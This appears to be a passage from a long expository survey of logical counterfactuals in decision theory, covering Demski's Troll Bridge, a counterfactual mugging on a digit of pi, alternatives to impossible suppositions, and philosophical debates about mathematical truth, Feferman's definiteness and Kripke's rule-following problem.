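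The reader did quote a relevant remark by Soares. On Soares's view, the reason to write a program that compares outcomes and returns the best action is to make it contradictory for the program to return a worse one. A good program therefore makes the rejected actions impossible, and this isn't a defect in its reasoning. This seems right about the finished program, but to reject an action the program still needs a payoff for it, and Soares doesn't say in the remark where those payoffs come from.

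### The Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem in which an agent rejects a good action because taking it would prove the agent's own reasoning inconsistent. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses because its theory is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge under it, an outcome worth −10. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

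The earlier mathematical version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has the same structure with different payoffs. Its agent needs only one search, because it already knows what the safe action yields. With Demski's payoffs the two programs are:

```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        return 10 if (PA is consistent) else -10
    return 0

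def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() == 'cross' implies world() == 10":
        return "cross"
    return "stay"
```

Both programs need an oracle. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10, so PA proves this.
4. A successful search for a proof is finite, and PA can check it. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
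5. From lines 1, 3 and 4, PA proves both that the agent gets −10 and that it gets 10. PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Lines 2 to 6 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. So if PA proves B, then B is true.
8. PA can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

If PA also proved that crossing yields 10, the agent would cross, PA would prove that the agent crosses, and PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent finds no such proof, stays, and gets 0, even though the bridge was safe.

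The diagonal rule does not help, because this agent already behaves as though it had the rule. If PA proved that the agent stays, it would also prove, by the principle of explosion, that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross, so PA never proves that the agent stays. Unlike the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, the proof of B does not depend on the agent staying.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as though it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. Demski does not criticise the decision itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent and so cannot establish that the bridge is safe.

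*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* traces the fault to the inference in line 3, from the agent's crossing to the success of its search. This inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. Surgery on a causal graph prevents such inferences, but nobody had a good equivalent for logic.

The example was originally aimed at a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant about the length of proofs. PA can prove contradictory payoffs for an action that an agent with a proof limit does not take, and one might hope that the payoff with the much shorter proof is the one the action would really have had. Suppose the agent at the bridge has a proof limit. PA proves that crossing yields −10, with a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. PA also proves that crossing yields 10, with a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it stays. This second proof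 must be longer than the limit, or the agent would have found it and crossed, so the short proof supports −10, the payoff that seems wrong.

#### A version with probabilities

Demski's second version shows that an agent that weighs risks may refuse to cross even if it thinks its theory is probably consistent. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its theory proves. If it gives an action probability 0, it takes that action; this is the diagonal rule for probabilities. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and it stays if there is a tie. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the diagonal rule.

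1. Suppose the agent's theory proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Either its probability of crossing was 0, or crossing had the higher expected payoff.
4. By line 1, crossing had an expected payoff of −10, which is lower than 0. So the probability of crossing was 0.
5. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if the theory proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves it.

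The agent is now certain that crossing is worth −10, so it stays. The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose a collapse loses the agent only a millionth of a point, and an outsider thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the agent would cross for a good reason. She would value crossing at about 9.9. The agent would stay anyway, because the same proof would make it certain of the tiny loss.

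Practice at crossing might not help an agent. Agents that learn from experience often try actions at random, but Demski lets the troll punish random crossings too, because randomness is no better a reason to cross than the diagonal rule. He claims, without giving the proof, that an agent using a version of logical induction can cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, and then stop for good once it discovers the argument from Löb's theorem. A simple learner that never looks for proofs does better here if it starts out expecting the crossing to go well, because it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

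#### Whether the agent makes a mistake

One reader of Demski's post thought the agent's reasoning was quite sane. The reader argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do, so the bridge collapses.

Demski compared this with a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queen and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she should not make the sacrifice. He later conceded that it can be sensible to expect more mistakes after a move that looks foolish, but maintained that this is unreasonable if the move looks foolish only because one expects those mistakes. He allowed that the proof-based agent might have a separate reason not to cross, since it can never prove that the bridge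 is safe. The agent with probabilities has no such reason, because it could treat crossing as a calculated risk.

Another reader suggested that the agent's conditional is correct for an observer. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that the agent's theory is inconsistent and expect the bridge to collapse. On this view, the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause when it decides. This matches the earlier contrast between observing an output and supposing one, but it again requires an account of what a logical fact "causes".

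A third reply was that the argument does not apply to limited agents, since they can find only finitely many proofs and Löb's theorem applies to theories that contain arithmetic. For agents that act on proofs, the version with a proof limit counts against this reply, because the damaging proof in that version is short. Demski thinks the argument also works for agents that use probabilities, provided that they accept the proofs they can see and eventually see the damaging one.

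He concludes that agents of this kind need the diagonal rule to avoid spurious proofs, but that the rule causes trouble at the bridge. He also considers that the problem may be so hard that a reasonable theory of choice need not solve it.

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes avoiding this result by having the agent keep two estimates, one of what crossing would yield and one of what the agent should expect on learning that it crosses. The agent acts on the first. Suppose the first estimate is 10. In line 4 of the argument above, a proof that crossing yields −10 changes only the second estimate, so the agent might cross because the first is high, and the troll would not blow up the bridge. The argument therefore fails, PA no longer proves that crossing is bad, and the second estimate can also be 10.

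Demski believes he can construct a Dutch book against any agent whose two estimates differ, so they need to agree in practice and may differ only within a supposition. He said he had no concrete theory that would make them agree for a good reason. A reader objected that the agent must have some way to revise the first estimate, and that once somebody specified one, a new troll might punish agents for inconsistencies in that method instead.

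### A bet on a digit of pi

An agent may also have to suppose something impossible about arithmetic rather than about its own output. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin, and Wei Dai's updateless agent pays after losing the toss because paying is worthwhile on average. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been even.

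If the agent hasn't calculated the digit and gives each possibility a probability of one half, agreeing to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars on average. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) therefore says that an agent too weak to work out such a "logical coin" should agree to pay. The difficulty arises when the agent works out that the digit is even and the predictor then asks for the money.

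The case for paying is that the agent would have wanted this beforehand. If it could write the program that will later face the request, it would write one that pays even after proving that the digit is even. An agent that would refuse after doing the calculation therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before doing it. To have no such reason, it would have to keep the probabilities it had before it learned any mathematics and keep giving weight to worlds it now knows are impossible. For an agent that finds the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4, this would be like paying $100 to benefit its counterpart in a world where 2 + 2 is something else.

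Tiling is the research question of whether an agent would keep its own way of deciding. Earlier work considered agents that had to prove their actions acceptable, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

One argument against paying is that the predictor's question makes no sense if the digit is odd. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* points out that the predictor is asking what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even, but verification would have shown that it was odd. The predictor could instead lie to an agent that doesn't check, or imagine that the agent miscalculated, but in the second case the agent has to doubt its own reasoning.

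Another participant argued that an agent can win either way by trusting its calculation. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, asking the copy for $100 and letting it calculate the digit correctly. The agent could adopt the policy of paying only if its calculation gives an odd digit. If the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. If the digit is odd, the copy pays, so the predictor rewards the agent. But if the predictor makes the copy believe that an odd digit is even, the copy refuses and the agent gets no reward.

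| Policy when asked for $100 | Digit even | Digit odd, copy calculates correctly | Digit odd, copy believes it is even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the calculation gives an odd digit | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |

Always paying is the best policy on average only if the predictor works as in the last column. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the predictor does, which "had the digit been even" doesn't specify. One could stipulate that the predictor edits the copy's belief about the digit and everything that follows from that belief. But nobody has a general method for finding the belief and its consequences in an arbitrary program, and the right decision may depend on how the predictor makes the edit.

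Another suggestion is for the predictor to compare proof lengths. It would predict that the agent pays when "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay". This works only if the digit's parity is hard to prove. If there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, both conditionals follow immediately by explosion, and the agent might miss the reward through no fault of its own.

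### Doing without impossible suppositions

Some writers conclude that agents should not reason about impossible outputs at all. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, offers two ways to avoid such reasoning in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020). In her example, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and then takes action X, although it felt able to take action Y. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. If it still believes that it could have taken Y, it seems to need a world in which A returns Y, but no such world exists.

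Taylor's first alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. Before acting, the robot compared conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 5", as Slepnev's agent does, but these lose their meaning once it can prove what it did. Taylor sees this as a drawback because an observer with more computing power cannot use the same conditionals to judge whether the robot chose well. She also agrees that this view probably needs the diagonal rule, and so has trouble with the Troll Bridge.

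In her second alternative, the robot's code depends on its whole policy, meaning what it would do after every possible series of observations. A robot that would take Y on seeing the code "A" must have some other code, perhaps "B", so it would have seen "B" instead. This alternative world is consistent, but it differs from the actual one in the past as well as the future, since the programmers must have written different code. Proving that A returns X is no longer a problem for an agent that accepts this, because the agent does not assume that it would still have code A if it took Y.

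Demski objected in the comments that these other worlds could be very unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always given a reward of 10. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs might come from strange worlds in which the rewards vary widely. If a tenth of those worlds have far higher rewards than the real one, the agent should expect about one in ten agents with such programs to receive those rewards. It might keep going right in order to be that lucky agent, and never settle on going left.

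Taylor replied that the usual approach has a stranger consequence, because the agent must imagine that a program which picks the highest payoff picks 5 over 10. She finds it easier to imagine that the agent is not that kind of program. Demski then found the idea more plausible but still expected his objection to defeat it. Taylor described the idea as far from worked out. It does not specify which other program the agent would have had, which matters in some problems. At the Troll Bridge, for instance, a troll could punish an agent that imagined adding a crude exception to its own code.

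Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) treats the alternatives as changes to the agent's model of the world. Someone with complete information about an agent and its surroundings can find only one action that the agent could take. To get a decision problem, she has to forget some of this information, or pretend to, until several possibilities are consistent with the rest.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets that it maximises its payoff and remembers only that it takes 5 with some probability *p* and 10 otherwise. Its average payoff is 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p*, which is highest when *p* is 0, so it takes 10. It never has to reason from a false statement about its own code, so explosion does not arise. Leong regards the diagonal rule as a trick that lets an agent behave as though it had forgotten what it will do.

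With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box. Leong has the agent forget both its decision and the contents of the box. Agents who take one box get $1 million and those who take both get $1,000, so taking one is better. The predictor must still work out what an agent who always takes both would do on seeing a full box, which that agent can never see. Leong answers that the predictor can give the agent's program an input that represents this impossible situation. The predictor in the bet on pi could do the same, but it would still have to choose an input.

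An agent can also forget too much. Suppose that an agent who takes one box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while one who takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets everything about how it decides, it can't tell which later offer it would accept, so "take one box" no longer has a single payoff. Leong's remedy is to compare plans that cover all the choices. The best plan that begins with one box yields $1,002,000, and the best that begins with both yields $10,001,000. He describes the scheme as informal and has no general rule for what to forget. He suggests that there is no decision problem if no way of forgetting produces consistent alternatives.

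A more radical view is that when agents decide, they only learn which world they live in and do not affect it. In a LessWrong discussion, a participant who held this view applied it to a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. The first player gets nine times the second's number minus her own, and the second gets ten times the first's number minus his own.

| First player's choice | Second player's choice | First player gets | Second player gets |
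|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The theorist lists these four worlds and works out which kinds of player can be in each. For example, two copies of one program with the same input can be only in the first or the last, and copies that return 1 are better off. The theorist doesn't have to suppose that a program returns something other than its actual output, because each world has different players.

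A critic asked how the list would look for a digit of pi, since it would have to include a world with false arithmetic. If 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 = 1 + 1 = 3. But one can also write each 1 as 1 + 1 − 1, which makes 2 equal to (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) = 4. What is true in such a world depends on the order of the inferences. The participant replied that possible worlds exist only in an observer's mind, and that people make mistakes of this kind all the time.

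The participant also denied offering a method for making decisions, arguing that making them would require a freedom that nobody has. The critic doubted that anyone could do without such a method in everyday life, and the participant agreed that they still could not help looking for advice. A list of worlds shows which programs do well, but a program that has not yet returned its output still has to compare those worlds, and the result determines which of them is actual.

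## Whether logical facts are part of the territory

The reply to gRR in 2012 called a decision "part of the territory". Someone who says this of a logical fact, such as the fact that the program for the last digit of 7 to the power 103 returns 3, could be making any of three claims:

- Independence: the fact holds whatever anyone believes about it.
- Definiteness: a statement of this kind is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which.
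- Existence: the statement is about objects that exist, such as numbers or programs, as a statement about a river is about a river.

In *Math is Subjunctively Objective*, Yudkowsky accepts independence but does not settle existence. A shepherd who tracks his sheep with pebbles in a bucket has a belief (the bucket) and a reality for it to match (the sheep). Yudkowsky's belief that 2 + 3 = 5 is about more than sheep, and he asks where the matching reality is. He is quite confident that the statement is true, but much less confident about what its truth consists in.

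Philosophers hold these claims in various combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2009) defines platonism as the view that mathematical objects exist, are abstract, and do not depend on intelligent agents or their language, thought and practices. Truth-value realism is the view that every well-formed mathematical statement has one objective truth value, whether or not anyone can know it or derive it from current theories. Platonism doesn't guarantee truth-value realism, because mathematical objects might exist without our language determining which of them we mean. Truth-value realism doesn't require platonism either. Many nominalists, who deny that abstract objects exist, accept the sentence "there are prime numbers between 10 and 20" but interpret it so that it can be true even if numbers don't exist.

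The argument from determined outputs supports independence. If a program halts, its code and input determine every step of its run, including the last, whatever people reading the code believe. The argument also supports definiteness for statements about what halting programs return, because a finite check settles each one. It does not support existence, because a nominalist who does the 103 multiplications by hand also gets 3.

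Independence is less straightforward when the program is an agent, because the agent's beliefs are part of the run. The diagonal rule, for example, makes an agent's output depend on what the agent can prove about that output. But an agent doesn't return a value just because it believes it will. The agent with the inconsistent theory could prove both that it returns 1 and that it returns 2, yet it returned only 1.

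### The debate about 2 + 2 = 4

LessWrong participants argued about whether logical facts are part of the territory in the comments on *What Is Wrong With Our Thoughts*, a post about an essay by the philosopher David Stove. Stove had listed dozens of absurd things a philosopher might say about the number three, including that "3 is the fifth root of 243" is a tautology. Yudkowsky agreed that it is a tautology, but added that people have to observe tautologies empirically somehow. Another participant found this bizarre and could not imagine any experience that would convince a person that 2 + 2 = 3.

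A third participant tried to explain Yudkowsky's view. On this account, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 is about a mathematical system that would exist whatever the physical universe was like. The fact is in the territory, but a physical brain has to discover it by working through logical conclusions. If someone is unsure of the answer, her uncertainty is about how well her brain works, and the logic itself is not vague.

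An opponent replied that this argument would put everything outside the universe, because uncertainty about a river doesn't make the river uncertain either, yet the river is part of the universe. The opponent concluded that mathematics belongs in the ordinary territory, as "an aspect" of it. The first speaker answered that the opponent had the argument backwards. The first speaker had started from the premise that logical truths hold in every possible universe and so are not facts about this one, and had concluded from this that the uncertainty must be in people's heads.

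The two disagreed about whether, or at least where, mathematical facts exist, but they agreed that these facts are independent and that the uncertainty is in the map.

A commenter who defended formalism, the view that mathematics is about systems of symbols and rules, argued that the facts of mathematics belong to the map and are "cartographic, rather than geographic". In arithmetic modulo 3, where counting goes 0, 1, 2 and back to 0, the formula "2 + 2 = 1" is correct. According to this commenter, people who insist that 2 + 2 is "in fact" 4 mean that ordinary arithmetic is the system that best describes the physical world, which is an empirical claim that mathematicians don't make when they do mathematics.

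This is compatible with logical facts being independent of observers, even though it sounds like a denial that they are part of the territory. Another participant also thought that only observation can show where Peano arithmetic applies, but said that 2 + 2 = 4 in Peano arithmetic whether or not anyone observes it. A paper map is itself an object, and the number of rivers drawn on it doesn't depend on what its readers think. Facts about a formal system can be independent of its users in the same way.

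#### Reasoning as evidence

The participant who placed mathematics outside the physical universe also explained how a calculation can be evidence for a logical truth. Suppose that when a woman adds two numbers she is right 95 per cent of the time, one too high 2 per cent of the time, one too low 2 per cent of the time, and otherwise wrong by more. She adds 2 and 2 and gets 4. If the sum is 4, the probability of this answer is 0.95. If the sum were 3, her answer would be one too high, which has a probability of 0.02. Her answer therefore favours 4 over 3 by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5 to 1. (The comment gives 42.5 to 1, a slip in the arithmetic.)

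She then pushes two piles of two pebbles together and counts the result. She thinks such counts match the true sum 90 per cent of the time and come out one too high 4 per cent of the time. A count of 4 would therefore favour a sum of 4 over 3 by 22.5 to 1. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, the methods together favour 4 over 3 by about 1,069 to 1.

The calculation treats her reasoning as an instrument she can read, like a thermometer, and it works the same way wherever the fact is located. It does involve a counterpossible, because 0.02 is the probability that she would get her answer if 2 + 2 were 3. She can estimate that probability only from her record on other sums. The participant admitted skipping the harder question of where such error rates come from and how to revise them together with beliefs about arithmetic.

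#### What a probability for a digit describes

If probabilities are part of a map, they are usually taken to map a range of possible worlds, but a given digit of pi is the same in every possible world. A LessWrong writer proposed in 2025 that a probability instead describes all the real processes about which the reasoner knows equally much. A coin toss is grouped with every other toss she knows equally little about, and about half of those land heads. Similarly, the 1,253,725,569th digit of pi is grouped with all the other digits she knows nothing about, and about half of those are even.

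For the woman who has the program for the last digit of 7 to the power 103, the relevant group changes as she thinks. At first she might group this digit with other last digits she hasn't worked out, and give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1. When she notices that the last digits of powers of 7 cycle through 7, 9, 3, 1, but hasn't divided the exponent by 4, she can group it with the last digits of other large powers of 7 and give each of those four possibilities 0.25. After the division she knows that the answer is 3, which was the program's output throughout.

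This explains how a probability between 0 and 1 can be reasonable for a fixed fact, without our having to imagine a world in which the fact is different. It doesn't settle whether mathematics is part of the territory, because it assumes that digits of pi can count as "processes in the real world" alongside coin tosses. The claim that half of the unknown digits are even is also mathematical, and people support it mainly by counting the digits computed so far. The writer recommends the narrowest group that still leaves the reasoner uncertain, but the reasoner has to judge which of her knowledge is relevant.

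### A decision as a physical event

In 2012 Nesov questioned whether it is useful to call a decision a logical fact. One could equally describe it as a physical event and ask what that event implies about the decisions of near-copies elsewhere. One could identify the event by its coordinates in space and time, without mentioning a program or even an agent.

Another participant asked how an agent would represent such a fact. The agent can write down "the program with source code X returns Y" and derive consequences from that. It would seem to need the laws of physics and its own position to do the same for a physical event, and it would still be drawing logical consequences. Nesov answered that the agent could do this the way people find their way home. People don't need to define the world they are in, because their surroundings supply whatever they leave out.

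A third participant partly agreed with Nesov. Someone who has a detailed physical model of every copy of an agent, and knows that all the copies like cake, learns nothing more from being told that the program likes cake. But this participant saw no physical counterpart for cases in which one mathematical object affects another and neither runs on any machine. Slepnev's and Nesov's models are such cases, since nobody could run their agents long enough to see an output.

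In Yudkowsky's example of the two calculators, the engineer had inspected every transistor but still didn't know what the screens would show. Describing a decision physically likewise leaves the agent just as uncertain, because it still has to work out what follows from the description. The agent can then say it is uncertain about a future event instead of a program's output.

#### Statements and what they describe

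While discussing the bet on a logical coin, Nesov also distinguished mathematical statements from the structures they refer to. A post had suggested building an updateless agent with a "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical statements that would record how much the agent's designer cares about each way they might turn out. Nesov objected that statements are part of the agent's map, and that an agent that cares about the physical world should extend its concern to the structures rather than the statements.

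For example, "the program returns 3" and "the program returns the square root of 9" are two statements about the same run. Distinguishing statements from runs makes the 2012 remark about inconsistency more precise. A contradiction is a relation between statements, so an agent's map can contain one, but no run of the program returns both 3 and 7.

The distinction creates a problem for agents that reason about impossible suppositions. If a digit of pi is even, there is no structure in which that digit is odd. An agent that cares only about structures then seems to have no reason to pay $100 for the sake of the odd case, unless its uncertainty about which structures exist gives it one. The distinction also relies on structures that statements can refer to, and philosophers disagree about what these structures are.

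### How far definiteness reaches

The case for a definite result is strongest for programs that halt, but even a finite run may be too long for anyone to carry out, as with Slepnev's 2010 agent. A few mathematicians, known as ultrafinitists, doubt that such runs have definite results. Most mathematicians accept that they do, relying on general principles such as induction.

Programs that never halt are a harder case. Suppose a program searches the proofs of Peano arithmetic (PA) and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program never halts, so it has no output and the argument from determined outputs doesn't apply. Someone who reasons classically holds that there is still a fact about whether the program halts. Intuitionists, who identify mathematical truth with having a proof, will not assert "it halts or it doesn't" until somebody has a way of establishing one or the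 other.

Some agents in this literature depend on facts of this kind. The agent with a halting oracle acts on the fact that certain searches never succeed, and the payoff for crossing the Troll Bridge depends on whether PA is consistent. The claim that these programs have determined outputs therefore requires more than the assumption that finite computations have definite results.

The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorems make the concept of a natural number vague. He reasoned that people can always extend what they count as grounds for a claim about all numbers. Wrigley argues in *Is the concept natural number vague?* that these grounds cannot be extended indefinitely in Dummett's sense, and that Dummett's conclusion fails even if one accepts his constructive approach to mathematics.

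#### Feferman's boundary

The logician Solomon Feferman placed the limit of definite mathematical truth between arithmetic and set theory. In *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?* (2011), he holds that people's conception of the positive integers, which starts from the tallies I, II, III, ..., is completely clear, and that every statement about them in the usual language of arithmetic is therefore true or false. This includes every claim that a particular program never halts.

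Feferman thought differently about the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of points on a line is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the whole line. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. The hypothesis concerns arbitrary sets of points, and Feferman considered the notion of an arbitrary subset of an infinite set inherently vague. He thought any attempt to make the notion definite, for example by allowing only sets that someone can define, would change what it is supposed to be about. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?* (1997), he called this belief a "gut feeling" that history and philosophy supported. The historical support was the long failure to settle the hypothesis, including a result by Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay that seemed to rule out settling it with a whole class of proposed new axioms.

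Feferman also proposed a formal test for whether a statement is definite. It uses a system that applies classical logic to claims about definite collections and intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume "A or not A", to the rest. A statement A is formally definite in such a system if the system proves "A or not A". Rathjen (2018) explains that calling a statement definite means saying that it is true or false. If calling a statement true only amounts to asserting it, then calling A definite is the same as accepting "A or not A".

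Feferman conjectured that the continuum hypothesis is not formally definite in a system that includes the set of all sets of natural numbers but has no general rule for forming such sets of subsets. Rathjen (2016) proved this in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. If the system also allows one to form the set of all subsets of any set, however, the hypothesis becomes formally definite. The result therefore shows what follows from treating certain collections as definite, but not which collections should be treated that way.

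The philosophical part of the case is disputed. Parsons (2016), in *Reply to Feferman, Koellner, Tait, and Sieg*, criticises a priori arguments that the continuum hypothesis has no determinate truth value. Another objection is that Feferman's standard, whether a concept is "clear enough", is vague. That is a serious weakness if the standard has to admit arithmetic but exclude the theory of sets of whole numbers.

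#### An objection to the step from numbers to truth

Feferman wrote that the conception of the numbers is completely clear, "and thence" that all arithmetical statements are definite. Joel David Hamkins and Ruizhi Yang (2013) argue in *Satisfaction is not absolute* that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. They rely on a theorem about models of set theory, which are structures where its axioms hold. If the axioms are consistent, there are two models that have the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, but a certain arithmetical sentence is true of those numbers in one model and false of them in the other.

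This is possible, even though the truth of an arithmetical sentence depends only on the numbers, because both models contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, somewhat like Caesar in Heck's example. They therefore also contain extra "sentences", whose lengths are extra numbers and which nobody could write down even with unlimited time. The models disagree about one of these. Hamkins and Yang point out that models with the same numbers always agree about sentences of ordinary finite length.

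Feferman could answer that a person who understands the tallies has already excluded the extra numbers, and with them the strange sentences. But to exclude them she must mean something definite by "finite", and whether she does is part of the dispute. Hamkins and Yang conclude that believing in definite arithmetical truth is a further commitment that needs its own justification. They also show that the same pattern recurs at higher levels. For example, two models can share all their arithmetical truths and still disagree about statements concerning arithmetical truth.

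The theorem does not affect the determined output of a halting program. The statement that a given program returns 3 has ordinary length, so models with the same numbers agree about it. Models with different numbers also agree, because they all contain the same finite run. If a program never halts, however, models with different numbers can disagree about whether it halts, since a model with extra numbers may contain a "run" whose length is one of them. A general theory of mathematical truth therefore needs the inference Feferman marks with "thence", but a decision that an agent reaches after finitely many steps is definite without it.

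### Three readings of "the program returns 3"

For a platonist, the program and the number 3 are abstract objects, and the program returned 3 before there were any computers. A machine that runs the program only puts the algorithm into physical form. This view easily explains independence. But abstract objects, on the usual definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, have no location in space or time and cause nothing. Yudkowsky's graph for timeless decision theory has an arrow from the abstract output to the agent's act. If arrows stand for causes, a platonist can't accept this one literally, but she could treat it as a record of what an observer may infer, which is all that the argument about calculators established.

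Some LessWrong writers wanted to avoid positing an abstract realm. *The role of mathematical truths* lists this among its aims, along with explaining what it would take to convince a rationalist that 2 + 2 = 3. *Supernatural Math* reads mathematical truths as conditional claims that if a physical system satisfied one statement, it would also satisfy another, whether or not any such system exists.

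Structuralists have developed this idea in more detail. In Geoffrey Hellman's "modal structuralism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an arithmetical sentence is a claim about what must hold in any structure that satisfies a strong version of Peano's axioms. "The program returns 3" then means that anything arranged like the natural numbers must contain a pattern corresponding to a run that ends in 3. No such structure has to exist, but one must be possible. Otherwise every claim of this form would be true for lack of counterexamples, including the one for "the program returns 7". A claim about a halting program requires less than most of arithmetic does, because a finite structure large enough to contain the run is sufficient.

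Feferman called his view conceptual structuralism. He held that mathematical objects exist only as conceptions in people's minds, and that mathematics is objective because these conceptions stay stable when many people share and criticise them. One of his comparisons is with chess. People invented the rules, but it is an objective fact that a player with a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, whatever she believes. Feferman thus accepted that every statement of arithmetic is definitely true or false, while denying that numbers exist independently of people.

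A formalist takes "the program returns 3" to mean that certain rules can derive a certain string of symbols, which is a claim about a finite process. "There is a derivation of this string" has the same form as "this program halts", so a formalist who accepts that rules have definite consequences already accepts independence for determined outputs. The claim that no derivation exists has the same form as "this program never halts". A system is consistent if no contradiction can be derived in it, so a formalist who says that a system is consistent needs a reason to treat that claim as definite too.

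The program returns 3 on all three readings. The readings differ about what exists, but no agent in this literature needs to settle that question to compare its payoffs. Dummett liked to quote the logician Georg Kreisel's remark that the real problem is the objectivity of mathematics, not the existence of mathematical objects.

### What settles which program a device runs?

The discussion so far has taken the agent's program as given, but something has to connect a physical agent with one program rather than another. The strongest objection to the claim that an agent has a determined output is that nothing makes this connection. The objection comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Kripke asks what makes it true that a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 means addition by "plus", when her past answers fit just as well with "quus", a function that agrees with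 addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5.

The same question arises for a machine that finds last digits of powers of 7. Suppose that it has only ever worked on exponents below 100. Its record fits two functions:

| Exponent | Function F | Function G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | last digit of the power | last digit of the power |
| 100 and above | last digit of the power | 7 |
| 103 | 3 | 7 |

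Someone now enters 103 and the machine shows 7. It may have been computing F and malfunctioned, or it may have been computing G correctly. Opening the case doesn't obviously help. Suppose a cracked connection makes the display stick at 7 once the exponent reaches 100. A physicist can describe the crack and predict its effects, but her description doesn't include whether the crack is a fault or part of the design.

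Hanson asked which program one is, a question about the level of description. Kripke's objection applies even after someone has chosen a level, because it is about the difference between what a device does and what it is supposed to do. It also separates two descriptions of a decision that Nesov treated as interchangeable, the physical event and the logical fact about the code. If a robot in Newcomb's problem has code that returns "opaque box alone", but a voltage spike makes its arm take both boxes, the two descriptions differ.

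#### The replies and their costs

If the decision is defined as whatever the device does, then every device makes one decision on each occasion, and nothing counts as a malfunction. But code and input no longer determine the decision, so a predictor that reads the code may get it wrong. The argument that forecast and choice must match because they are the same output computed twice then fails.

Another reply appeals to the designer. She wrote a program that computes F, so a machine that shows 7 for 103 has malfunctioned. Engineers talk this way, and it gives the procedure one output. But the output then depends on her intentions, and Kripke can ask what makes it true that she meant F. If the answer is that she wrote "multiply", he can ask what makes that word mean multiplication. Agents without a designer, such as human beings, would have no determined output on this account.

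A third approach is to ask what the device would do under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and no breakdowns. Kripke objects that "no breakdowns" has to mean that the device does what it should. The answer is then F or G depending on which one defines what the device should do, so the approach assumes what it was meant to establish.

Simplicity seems more promising, since F has a shorter description than G. A reasoner who has to guess how the machine will behave should probably bet on F. Kripke would reply that simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about a fact, while he is asking whether there is such a fact at all. If we define the program the machine runs as the simplest one that fits, the output is determined, but only relative to a standard of simplicity, and different programming languages can rank the same two programs differently.

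Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a related but more extreme worry. They argued that, with enough ingenuity, one can interpret almost any object, even a wall, as running almost any program. Searle concluded that computation depends on an observer. David Chalmers replied that an object runs a program only if its parts would also have gone through the right steps on other inputs, which is true of a working calculator but not of a wall. This condition rules out the absurd cases by tying programs to causal structure. But a calculator still runs several programs at different levels of detail, and a crack in a machine changes its causal structure. A defender who wants to say the cracked machine still computes F therefore needs a reason to ignore the crack.

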